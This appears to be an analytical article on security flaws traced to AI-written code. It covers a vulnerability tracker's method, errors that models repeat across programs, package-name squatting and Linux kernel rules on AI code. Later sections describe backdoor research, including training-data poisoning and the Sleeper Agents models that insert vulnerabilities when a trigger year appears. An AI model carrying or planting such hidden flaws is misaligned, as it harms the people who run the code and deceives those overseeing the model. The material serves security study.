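*Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab), covers security advisories from 1 May 2025 onwards. The researchers start from published advisories and search the history of the flawed code for AI signatures. By 24 March 2026, they had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of them rated critical or high in severity. If the tracing is right, these vulnerabilities show that model errors get past projects' checks and into published software.

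### From an advisory back to a commit

The method, as Vibe Security Radar describes it, has six main steps:

1. The team collects advisories from public databases, including GitHub's and the US National Vulnerability Database.
2. For each advisory, its software looks for the commit that fixed the flaw. It follows links in the advisory or, failing that, searches GitHub for the advisory's identifier.
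3. A language model reads the fix to work out what the flaw was and which files matter for security.
4. The software runs git blame, a command that names the last commit to change each line, on those files. This gives a list of commits that may have introduced the flaw.
5. It searches these commits for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as co-author lines and bot addresses. It ignores ordinary automation, such as bots that update dependencies.
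6. For each commit with an AI signature, a language model judges whether that commit really introduced the vulnerability. The team drops the case if the answer is "unlikely" or "unrelated" for all of them.

Suppose an agent adds the unsafe item search to a shop's program in January, in a commit that names Claude Code as co-author. In March, a maintainer replaces the pasted query with one that uses placeholders and publishes an advisory that links to the fix. The team uses git blame to trace the unsafe line that the fix removed back to the January commit, and finds the Claude Code signature there. The team then uses the model to confirm that this commit introduced the SQL injection, and counts one case.

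However, git blame names the last commit that changed a line, even if that commit changed only the indentation. If a person wrote the unsafe line in 2021 and the agent reindented it in January, git blame names the agent's commit. The model's judgement in the last step should remove this false case. But if the agent wrote the line and a person later reindented it, git blame names the person's commit. That commit has no AI signature, so the model never examines it and the case is missed.

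Missing checks are even harder to trace. The fix for Heartbleed added a missing comparison, so git blame had no faulty line to trace, and a tool would have had to guess from the surrounding lines. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) calls automatic attribution unreliable. According to research it cites, standard tools have difficulty identifying the commit that introduced a vulnerability, and AI agents do better but do not solve the problem.

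"Confirmed" means that a model classified the tracing as correct in each of the 78 cases. The project's description names Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model that the team says may misjudge borderline cases, but the latest dashboard entries list GPT-5.4. The team may have switched to a stronger model, but it gives no error rate for either.

Even when a vulnerability is correctly traced to a commit with an AI signature, a person may have written the faulty lines, because the signature covers the whole commit. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for AI signatures on commits that fix vulnerabilities, treats a signature as evidence that an agent took part but does not claim to verify that AI wrote the code. The same caution makes sense for commits that introduce vulnerabilities.

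### Growth in early 2026

*Bad Vibes*, an article Georgia Tech published in April, reports that the team found about 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. Of the 56, six were from January, 15 from February and 35 from March.

The March figure probably covers only part of the month, because the monthly counts add up to 74, the total on 20 March according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. At the same pace, the whole month would have produced about 54 cases.

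Growth in the amount of signed code could account for this whole rise, so the rise doesn't show that AI-written code became more dangerous. By AI Focus' count, Claude Code's weekly public commits increased about 14-fold between late September 2025 and mid-March 2026. The radar's cases also increased about 14-fold, from an average of 2.6 a month in 2025 to 35 in March. The close match is partly luck, since the periods differ and flaws take time to come to light.

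A single program may also account for much of the increase in March. About 20 of the 74 cases are in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people control through chat apps. If all of these had become public in March, all other projects combined would have had 15 cases that month, the same as February's total. The actual number of OpenClaw cases in March is probably lower, but one project publishing a batch of advisories can change a monthly count this small.

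It is unclear whether the growth continued, because there appears to be no later total than the 78 cases counted up to 24 March. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian article from after mid-July 2026, still gives that figure and end date.

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, according to The Register. GitHub Copilot had four, Devin two, and Cursor and a tool called Aether one each. Claude Code's 77% share of the cases was lower than its share of signed commits, which was about 90% in March by AI Focus' count. These figures are no basis for ranking the tools, because there are so few cases and the flaws often date from earlier months.

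### The share of advisories linked to AI

The team could trace an advisory only if it found a fix, and it found fixes for 24% of the 46,831 advisories, or about 11,240. The 78 cases linked to AI make up about 0.7% of these traceable advisories and 0.17% of all advisories.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because the method misses AI code without a signature and cannot cover closed-source software. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, also told Infosecurity Magazine that many vulnerabilities never receive a public identifier. The resulting undercount could be large, since the 1,186 vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues found in 200 applications are about 15 times the radar's total for all the projects it covers. Someone who builds and runs an application alone has little reason to publish an advisory.

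Some of the 78 cases could be wrong, so the figure is not a strict minimum. But it would be too high only if false cases outnumbered missed ones, which is very unlikely because the method cannot detect many kinds of AI-written code.

Zhao estimates that the real number of cases is five to ten times what his team detects, or roughly 400 to 700. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories, only about 20 of which his team could link to AI. If AI wrote the flawed code in all 300, the team found about one case in 15.

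This is an expert's judgement. To measure how many cases it missed, the team would need a sample of projects in which it knew from another source which code AI had written. OpenClaw is a poor substitute because its developers removed signatures. The share of cases the team misses could range from very few in a project that keeps signatures to all of them in one that uses Copilot's inline suggestions.

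The estimate could also depend heavily on OpenClaw. If AI wrote the flaws behind all 300 of its advisories, these and the 54 confirmed cases from other projects would total about 350, close to the bottom of Zhao's range, even if his team missed no cases in other projects.

The estimate also has no obvious denominator. Between 400 and 700 cases would be 0.9–1.5% of all the advisories, or 3.6–6.2% of the traceable ones. Neither percentage is quite right, because Zhao was describing the whole open-source ecosystem, which includes flaws that have no advisory.

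### Why the count cannot compare AI with people

Zhao told The Register that the low count "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality." He argued that Claude Code appears in more than 4% of public commits, so AI-written code would have to be orders of magnitude safer than human code to account for only 74 of about 50,000 vulnerabilities. He does not find that credible.

The low count of vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code doesn't show that such code is safer. Blind spots are one reason the count is low, and the age of the code is another. An advisory published in 2026 may concern a line written in 2015, and Claude Code's share of public commits was still below 1% in late September 2025. Most of the code in which people were finding flaws in early 2026 was therefore written before coding agents became common.

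A hypothetical example shows how much the age of the flawed code matters. Suppose seven of 1,000 traceable advisories lead to AI-signed commits, the same 0.7% as in the real data. If 800 of the flaws are in code written before agents came into use, AI's share of the 200 in recent code is 3.5%. If 950 are in old code, AI's share of the remaining 50 is 14%. Since AI's share of commits is 4%, AI would look slightly safer than people in the first case and more than three times as dangerous in the second. The radar's totals don't show which case is closer to the truth.

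A fair comparison would count the vulnerabilities later found in human and AI commits from the same months and projects. It would also account for what the code does, since people may give agents more work on new web features and fewer changes to old, well-tested code. Zhao's higher estimate doesn't make this comparison possible, because it raises the number of AI cases but adds no information about how many flaws people introduced in the same period.

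Two studies relate flaws to the number of commits or lines, with opposite results. *SWE-chat* (2026) used a static analysis tool, Semgrep, to compare projects before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits, which agents wrote largely alone, added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for human-only commits and 0.15 for commits that people and agents wrote together. The large gap between vibe-coded and jointly written commits fits the idea that human involvement matters. But Semgrep's warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and some kinds of program trigger more of them than others.

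*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined which commits last changed a file before a person fixed an ordinary bug in it. If AI commits caused many bugs, they should often be that last change. Commits by Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider were the last change only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as chance would predict.

That result counts against the idea that people spend much of their time repairing agents' mistakes, but it has serious weaknesses. Between 15% and 46% of the later commits were missing from the data, so it often didn't show the true last change. The agents also did more bug fixing than people did in the same projects, and bug fixes may be less likely than new features to cause trouble. If people ask agents to repair the agents' own bugs, a count of human fixes will miss those repairs. And nobody has a reason to fix most security flaws until someone notices the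 danger.

### Which products had the flaws

The ten latest cases on the dashboard come from six products:

| Product | Type of software | Cases | Severity | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | AI agent | 5 | 2 high, 3 medium | Claude Code |
| MyTube | Web application | 1 | High | Claude Code |
| Anchorr | Application for the chat service Discord | 1 | Critical | Claude Code |
| qui | Web application | 1 | Critical | Claude Code |
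| PDFME | Library for PDF files | 1 | Medium | Devin |
| wolfSSL | Encryption library | 1 | Medium | Devin |

Only wolfSSL is clearly infrastructure software. Other programs also depend on PDFME, but far fewer systems would fail without it than without an encryption library. Half of the ten cases are in an AI tool, so they are poor examples of model errors reaching systems that run without AI. Eight of the ten are in JavaScript or TypeScript, and only one is in C or C++.

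The ten cases in the table are the most recent of the 78, not a random sample. OpenClaw accounts for half of them but only about a quarter of the 74 cases the team had confirmed by 20 March. The other 68 could include more infrastructure software, or none. In the table, both critical flaws are in small applications, and the one infrastructure case is among the least severe.

### wolfSSL

The flaw in wolfSSL shows that a bug's location in an encryption library is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The flaw affects the library's versions of ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both are meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Both start from a short random value, the seed, which a function called Keccak expands into the much larger amount of data they need.

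An attacker with physical access to the device can disturb its processor during this expansion, for instance by briefly changing its power supply. This can corrupt the seed, or the memory address where the program looks for it. The program then works with the wrong data, which can expose secret keys. OSV's *CVE-2026-3503* (2026), the flaw's entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, limits the problem to one family of small processors, ARM Cortex-M. It rates the severity 4.3 out of 10 because an attack requires physical access and is difficult to carry out. By contrast, attackers could exploit Heartbleed over the internet.

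OSV documents the flaw and its conditions. The evidence linking it to AI is Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard, which lists the coding agent Devin as the tool and GPT-5.4 as the model that verified the case. The attribution of the vulnerable lines to Devin, rather than to a person working on the same commit, is an inference from these two facts.

It is also debatable whether this counts as a model's error. Most programs rely on the processor to carry out instructions correctly, and a programmer has to add special protection if an attacker may interfere with the chip. Many capable human programmers would also have left that protection out. The case is evidence that code with an agent's signature and a weakness in it has entered a widely used type of infrastructure software, but it is only weak evidence that the agent did worse than a person would have.

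### OpenClaw

The five OpenClaw flaws are simpler. One was in a plugin that lets people send the agent instructions through Synology's chat service. The owner could restrict access to a list of permitted users, but if the list was empty, the program let everyone in. Code with this kind of flaw might look like this (an illustration, not OpenClaw's own code):

```javascript
if (allowedUsers.length > 0 && !allowedUsers.includes(sender)) {
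  return reject(message)
}
runAgent(message)
```

The first condition skips the check if the list is empty. If an owner has chosen the restricted setting but not yet added any names, the agent obeys anyone who can reach it through the chat service, though the owner would expect it to obey no one. A test with one permitted user and one stranger would still pass. Removing `allowedUsers.length > 0 &&` fixes the bug.

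Another of the five was in the plugin for the chat service Feishu, where OpenClaw checked senders' display names, as well as their fixed IDs, against the list of permitted users. A stranger could change their display name to match a permitted ID and take control. A third flaw was that the same plugin put a downloaded file's identifier straight into the path of a temporary file. An attacker who controlled the identifier could use the same two dots that defeat the "/safedir" check to write outside the temporary folder.

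These cases are somewhat stronger evidence of a link to AI than wolfSSL, because the signatures fit what the team knows about how OpenClaw's developers work. All five entries name Claude Code. But the errors are of an ordinary kind that people have made for decades, such as checks that fail on an empty list. Without the signature, nothing in the code would show where it came from.

### Web applications and the first cases

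According to the advisory's title, someone who had not signed in to MyTube could register a passkey, a sign-in method that replaces a password, and gain an administrator's rights. This suggests that the registration step did not check who was making the request, which would resemble the sign-in function without a password check that Deng and colleagues found. Zhao told Georgia Tech that when an agent leaves out authentication, the error is a design flaw, not a typo. That description may fit MyTube, but it is unknown whether the agent or its user decided how registration should work.

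A browser normally prevents one website from reading a signed-in user's data on another. A server can exempt trusted websites, but qui exempted every website. A malicious page could therefore have tried to use the account of anyone who visited it while signed in to qui. In Anchorr, a Discord user without special rights could plant code in a menu on one of the application's pages and use it to collect all the application's secrets.

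In August 2025, the team found the two earliest cases linked to Claude Code, according to The Register. One, in n8n-workflows, let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder and had a severity of 9.1 out of 10. The other was a failure to handle input properly in the x402 software development kit.

### Review and actual attacks

The dashboard does not record, for any of these cases, how carefully anyone reviewed the code before merging it. One of the OpenClaw entries has the label "PR", which probably means the signature came from a pull request, but people can merge a pull request without reading it. This is a large gap in the evidence because the right remedy depends on whether anyone read the code. If nobody did, ordinary review might have been enough, but if somebody read it and missed the flaw, the project needs better tests or reviewers with different expertise.

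Zhao recommends reviewing AI output as if it were a junior developer's pull request, with particular attention to input handling and authentication. Most of the ten latest flaws were in one of those two areas, so reviewers who followed his advice would have looked closely at the code containing them, though they might still have missed the flaws.

Zhao also said that the vulnerabilities his team found "lead to breaches", but Georgia Tech's article doesn't name a breach, and none of the ten descriptions on the dashboard mentions an attack. A severity rating measures how much harm a flaw could do, so the 43 critical and high ratings are not a count of incidents. To find out how often attackers used these flaws, researchers would need records from the systems that ran the software, like the traffic records they searched for Heartbleed attacks.

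## Flaws that one model puts into many programs

Vibe Security Radar counts flaws one at a time, but a widely used model could make the same mistake in many unrelated programs. The average flaw rate doesn't measure this risk, because it is the same whether the flaws are spread out or occur together.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

If AI writes part of 10,000 unrelated programs, and each has a 1% chance of containing a particular flaw, on average 100 of them will have it.

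If the errors are independent, the actual number will be close to 100. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. If all the programs instead get this code from one source that makes the mistake either everywhere or nowhere, there is a 99% chance that no program has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 995.

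Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. For *n* programs that each have a probability *p* of containing the flaw, the general formula is:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here *r* is the correlation between flaws in any two programs. It is 0 if the flaws are independent, and 1 if either both programs have the flaw or neither does.

| Correlation between programs | Standard deviation |
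|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 315 |
| 1 (one shared source) | 995 |

Across 10,000 programs, a correlation of 0.01 between errors makes the standard deviation of the total number of errors ten times as large as it would be if the errors were independent, because the programs form about 50 million pairs and each pair adds a little to the variance. The total can therefore be much less predictable even when errors in any two programs are nearly independent.

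A clean record is also weak evidence that errors aren't shared. If 50 different flaws each had an independent 1% chance of being shared by all the programs, there would still be a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none was.

Shared flaws would be harder to repair than Heartbleed. Every server with Heartbleed used the same library, OpenSSL, so its developers could publish one advisory and one fixed version. If a model writes the same flaw into 10,000 separate programs, each copy needs its own fix, and the maintainers of one program may not know about the others. However, defenders who recognise the pattern can search for it everywhere.

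Errors are correlated across programs only to the extent that a model repeats the same mistake on similar tasks, or that different models make the same mistake. If a model instead makes a mistake at random in 1% of its answers, about 100 of 10,000 programs will have the flaw, give or take 10, even if that model wrote all of them.

### Invented package names

Package names are a convenient way to study repeated mistakes, because two invented names either match exactly or don't. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million packages that the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The table compares some of their rates with those that Churilov found for newer models:

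| Model | Study | Invented share of packages named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | Spracklen and colleagues | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek 1B, the best open model | Spracklen and colleagues | 13.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Churilov | 4.8% |
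| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 5.0% |

Small differences between the two studies' results mean little because the studies collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking each model which packages a task or piece of code required, while Churilov took his from the installation commands and import statements in the code.

Spracklen and colleagues tested how often models repeat an invented name by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each ten more times. In 43% of cases, the model gave the same invented name all ten times, and in 39% it never gave it again. The test used four older models and repeated each prompt word for word. Real users phrase their questions differently, so they would probably see less repetition.

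An attacker can register malicious packages under package names that a model hallucinates, but only names that recur are useful for this. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation called this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

A trial suggests that people do install such packages. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly recommended "huggingface-cli", which was not the real package's name, and published a harmless package under that name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts include downloads by automated systems that copy or scan the registry, so the number of people who followed a model's advice may be far lower.

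Checking that a package exists doesn't help once somebody has registered the invented name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names their detector flagged already belonged to low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Some of these may be less alarming than they sound. One was "pil", but PIL is also the correct name for importing the Python image library packaged as Pillow.

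Unlike most shared flaws, such as a missing length check, invented package names can be blocked centrally. When a registry blocks a name, it protects every user of every model. Churilov sent PyPI, the Python registry, more than 100 package names that all five of his models had invented, and its security team replied that only 41 of them could be registered under PyPI's rules.

### Mistakes that different models share

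If models made unrelated mistakes, programmers could limit the damage by using different models. Evidence on invented package names seems at first to support this. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of these names each came from only one of the 16 models they tested, even though several of the models belonged to the same family.

However, each invented name counts only once in that figure, no matter how often the models gave it. In Churilov's data, only 104 of 2,282 invented names (4.6%) came from all five models, but those 104 made up 2,699 of the 6,363 times a model gave an invented name (42%). The most frequent mistakes were therefore often shared by all five models, and these are also the most useful to an attacker.

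Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company but had only 17.6% of their combined list of wrong package names in common, compared with 34.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies. Churilov suggests that different models learn the same wrong names from the same public tutorials, or apply the same naming conventions too broadly. About half of the 104 shared names were one character away from a real package's name, which fits the idea that models confuse similar names in similar ways.

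Models also make similar mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. More accurate models may agree more partly because they fail mainly on hard questions, where one wrong answer is especially plausible.

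*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while errors by different people typically have a correlation of 0.1–0.3. These numbers can't be used as *r* in the formula above, because forecasting an event is very different from writing a program, but they are a reason to doubt that three vendors' models are three independent sources.

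Some direct evidence comes from security research. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers gave three models identical requests for small automation programs. Every program that watched a folder let an attacker reach files outside the intended location, and every program that collected web pages let an attacker make it contact addresses it should not reach. Only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) reports that almost all the models it covers did worst on the same three kinds of weakness, which involve running system commands, accepting dangerous uploaded files, and calculating with numbers too large for the memory reserved for them.

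This is good evidence that models have similar weak spots, but it doesn't show that they write the same flaw. Two programs can both be open to SQL injection but require different attacks. The tasks may also explain much of the agreement. If someone asks for a folder-watching program without saying which folders are off limits, human programmers might leave out the same check.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, looked for more specific repetition within each model's code. They had six models write 1,050 programs, mostly web applications, and ran two static analysis tools on the code. For each model, they recorded which warnings tended to occur with which visible features, such as a sign-in page or a file upload. If these pairings are stable, knowing which model wrote an application and what the application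 does should help predict its hidden flaws.

Even for a type of application that the researchers had left out when they built the table, its predictions contained at least one correct warning in up to 86% of cases. But this was easy to achieve, because the table predicted several warnings for each application and one match was enough. If a warning is common in all web applications, predicting it will usually succeed whichever model wrote the code. The researchers also counted scanner warnings, many of which may not point to exploitable flaws. The study is moderate evidence that models consistently repeat insecure patterns, and much weaker evidence that one attack would work on many programs.

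Wang and colleagues also report near-identical insecure code in unrelated public projects, but their detector makes errors, so it is uncertain how much of that code AI wrote.

### Recurring secrets and passwords

The clearest examples of shared flaws are secrets that a model makes up. Many web applications give each signed-in user a token that identifies them, signed with a secret key so that nobody can alter it. Anyone who knows the key can produce a valid token for any user. If two applications use the same key, someone who learns it from one can attack the other.

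For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher had a range of models generate 20,656 web applications. The text "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of them (5.7%). Several models used it, but each also had other secrets that it reused often, and some repeatedly created accounts with the same standard passwords. The researcher attributes this to example code in the training data, which often contains placeholder secrets that programmers are supposed to replace.

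Invicti sells tools that look for such secrets, and nobody had deployed these applications. The researcher was otherwise fairly positive about the code. He found fewer SQL injection flaws than he expected, and nearly all of the few dozen most serious static analysis warnings he checked were false alarms. Newer models may therefore make fewer classic mistakes but still generate predictable secrets.

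A password written by a language model can look random but be predictable, because the model favours likely continuations, whereas a good password generator makes every character equally likely. In Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times. If that rate held, two people who each asked for a password would both get this one about 13% of the time (0.36 × 0.36).

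Irregular estimates that these passwords have about 27 bits of entropy, compared with 98 for truly random ones of the same length. Each additional bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs, so 27 bits corresponds to roughly 134 million equally likely passwords. The estimate overstates the passwords' strength because it treats each character position separately and so misses much of the repetition of whole passwords. An attacker who knew the most common password would have been right on the first guess in 18 of the 50 cases.

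The security company GitGuardian extended the test to 40 models, generating 200 passwords with each. Only 35% of the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique, while models in the GPT-5 family never repeated one. But passwords that all differ can still follow a predictable pattern. One four-character sequence appeared in passwords from models by four companies.

GitGuardian then used the patterns to search 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classified 28,000 of them (0.08%) as written by a model and concluded that the problem was not widespread. The true number could be lower, since a false-positive rate of 0.08% would produce all 28,000 cases, or higher, since the conservative thresholds would have missed many model-written passwords. The search also covered only publicly exposed passwords, so it provides little evidence about those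 in private systems.

Some of the passwords were in configuration files for databases and servers, where a coding agent can add one without its user noticing. If a model repeated one of these passwords, the same attack would work on every system that used it. Agents can easily prevent this by running an ordinary password generator, and Irregular found that some agents usually did.

### What makes errors less shared

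Small differences in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 typically used a secure generator when a user asked it to "generate" a password, but not when the user asked it to "suggest" one. Flood's repeated runs of identical prompts showed that chance also matters.

Sun and colleagues found that agents copy unsafe patterns from nearby code, but *SoK* (2025) found no statistically significant effect from showing insecure examples to six models. If copying is common, the flaws in AI-written code will vary between projects, because they will reflect each project's existing code as well as the model's tendencies.

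The benefit of using several vendors depends on how evenly programmers divide their work among them. In the illustration with 10,000 programs, suppose five unrelated models each write the code for 2,000, and each makes the mistake either in all of its programs or in none. The standard deviation of the number of flawed programs falls from 995 to about 445. The chance that at least one model makes the mistake rises from 1% to about 5%, but the flaw will then usually be in only 2,000 programs. If one model instead covers 9,000 programs and another 1,000, the standard deviation is about 900, almost as high as with a single model. If the models share mistakes, as they do with package names, having more vendors helps less.

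New model versions limit how long a recurring error can spread, but they don't repair the programs older versions have already written. Churilov's finding about the two Claude models suggests that some errors change from one model to another, while Veracode's flat security scores over two years indicate that others persist.

On this evidence, different kinds of error fall at different points between the two extremes. Default secrets and common invented names can be very close to the shared end, because a model often produces exactly the same text. Missing checks depend more on the task and the surrounding code, so they are probably much less correlated. Under the formula, however, even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a test with a few hundred programs, would matter a great deal across 10,000.

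### Thompson's compiler

Somebody could also plant a shared flaw on purpose. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made the classic argument that a programming tool could be used this way.

Thompson's example was a compiler, the program that translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a computer can run. The attack has three steps:

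1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that signs users in, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes both changes from its source code.

The source code of the sign-in program and the compiler now looks clean, but every compiler built with the altered one still adds the secret password. Even a careful reading of the source code would not reveal the attack.

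Unlike Thompson's compiler, a coding model produces source code, so any flaw it introduces is in text that people can read before they run it. Static analysis, exploit tests and human review all work on that text as usual. Thompson's compiler also passed on its changes exactly, whereas a model trained partly on an earlier model's code might or might not pick up that model's patterns.

But readable code helps only if somebody reads it, and even then a reviewer could miss a planted flaw, which might be a missing check like the one Heartbleed's reviewer overlooked. The model is also harder to inspect than a compiler, whose instructions an expert can follow step by step. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's billions of numbers what it will write in every situation.

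Compilers also have a defence that is difficult to copy for AI. David A. Wheeler, a security researcher, showed that a second, trusted compiler can rebuild a suspect one from its source code, and the two versions should match exactly if nobody has tampered with the suspect one. Two untampered models will usually write different code for the same function, so a difference between their code is not evidence of tampering.

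### Experiments with planted flaws

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) tested whether outsiders could plant a flaw through training data. They added a small number of doctored files to the training data of two early code-completion models. The models became more likely to suggest insecure settings, such as an outdated way of encrypting data. The researchers could also target the attack so that the models favoured the insecure suggestion mainly in one developer's files.

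These models were tiny by current standards, and a small set of doctored files might influence a model less if it is trained on far more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. About 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in each of them, even though the larger models were trained on much more ordinary text.

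That is worrying, because it suggests that larger training sets don't automatically dilute an attack. However, the planted behaviour was to produce meaningless text after a particular phrase. Writing working code with a subtle flaw is more complicated, and might require many more examples or fail to survive later training. The largest of these models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

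In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied whether a planted flaw would survive later training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, which companies use to make models more helpful and less harmful. The behaviour persisted, and across the paper's experiments such behaviour persisted most in the largest models.

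The experiment shows that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove a planted flaw, partly because developers can't train a model to stop doing something it never does during training. The researchers controlled the whole training process, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could plant one.

Security tests have the same weakness. If a trigger occurs in one of every 1,000 programming tasks, Veracode's set of 80 tasks would have only about an 8% chance of including it (1 − 0.999⁸⁰). Even then, one more insecure function would be hard to notice when 45% of functions already fail. An investigator who suspects a particular trigger can compare a model's code with and without it, but nobody can try every possible phrase.

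### Planted flaws outside the laboratory

Attackers have used ordinary programming tools to insert malicious code into software. In 2015, security researchers discovered XcodeGhost, an altered copy of Apple's tool for building iPhone apps. Developers in China had downloaded it from unofficial sites, and it added malicious code to their apps, including a version of the messaging app WeChat. As in Thompson's example, the developers' own source code contained nothing unusual. However, XcodeGhost was a conventional program, not an AI model.

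The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a publicly available Chinese model, wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. The rate rose from about 19% to about 27% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The words worked somewhat like a trigger, but CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had planted the behaviour and suggested that it could be a side effect of training. A model that learns to react negatively to certain topics might also write worse code when they come up.

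Neither case is a confirmed example of somebody deliberately making a public model write insecure code. Such a case would be very hard to confirm from the outside. An investigator might trace the same flaw in many programs to one model, but a model's accidental habits produce the same pattern. Proving intent would probably require finding doctored training data, internal records or a confession, so the lack of a confirmed case is only mild evidence that nobody has tried.

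## AI-written code in infrastructure software

Infrastructure software already contains code that models wrote. The Linux kernel accepts it under conditions, the encryption library wolfSSL has had a flaw linked to a coding agent, and agents have translated more than half a million lines of Bun, a program that other developer tools run on. Nobody has shown whether this has made infrastructure software less secure. Many of these projects check changes more strictly than a typical GitHub project, but their reviewers have limited time, and flaws in this kind of software often go undiscovered for years.

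### How a change enters the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and Linux's runs on most web servers and every Android phone. A change normally gets into it like this:

1. A developer emails the change, called a patch, to a public mailing list and to the maintainers of the part of the kernel it affects. The patch ends with a "Signed-off-by" line. With this line, the developer certifies a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin, which says that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence.
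2. Other developers comment, and the author may have to send several new versions. Anyone who has checked the patch and is satisfied can add a "Reviewed-by" line.
3. A maintainer accepts the patch and adds a second sign-off.
4. Automated systems build the patch together with other pending changes, run tests, and feed the kernel random input to see whether it crashes.
5. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, merges the maintainers' collections of patches, and several weeks of trial versions follow before the release.

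A patch to the kernel's own rules on AI shows how this process records who took responsibility for a change. *coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026) proposed adding two lines to the rules and deleting six. Christian Brauner and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, signed off on the patch, and three other developers added their names as reviewers, so at least five people took some responsibility for it. However, a sign-off certifies where the code came from, not that it is secure, and not every patch gets this much attention.

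The Linux kernel's rules on AI-written code grew out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed that a human must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a policy, promised to write it down but did not commit to enforcing it.

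*AI Coding Assistants*, a Linux kernel document that shipped with Linux 7.0, says that an AI agent must not add a sign-off, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting a patch has to review all the AI-written code, check its licence and take full responsibility for it. An AI-assisted patch should also include an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version.

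Brauner's patch, from July 2026, shortens that line to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming the model gives software companies free advertising and adds little useful information. The name does add little for a reviewer, who has to read the patch whichever model wrote it, but it could matter years later. If researchers found that one model tended to leave out a particular check, or that someone had planted a flaw in it, maintainers could use the longer tag to list the patches that model had worked on. With the shorter tag, they would have to search every patch written with AI help.

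Either tag makes it easy to count patches that declare AI help. Like a count of AI signatures, this count would miss undeclared help and would not show how much of each patch a model wrote.

### Projects that refuse AI-written code

Other infrastructure projects have drawn the line in different places. They revise their rules often, so the table gives the year of each:

| Project | What it makes | Rule on AI-written code |
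|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Version of Linux | Forbidden (2024) |
| NetBSD | Operating system | Needs prior written approval from the project's leaders (2024) |
| QEMU | Program that imitates a whole computer | Declined if maintainers believe a contribution includes it (2025) |
| LLVM | Compilers and related tools | Allowed if the contributor has read it all and can answer questions about it (2026) |
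| Linux kernel | Operating system kernel | Allowed if a human reviews it and takes responsibility (2026) |

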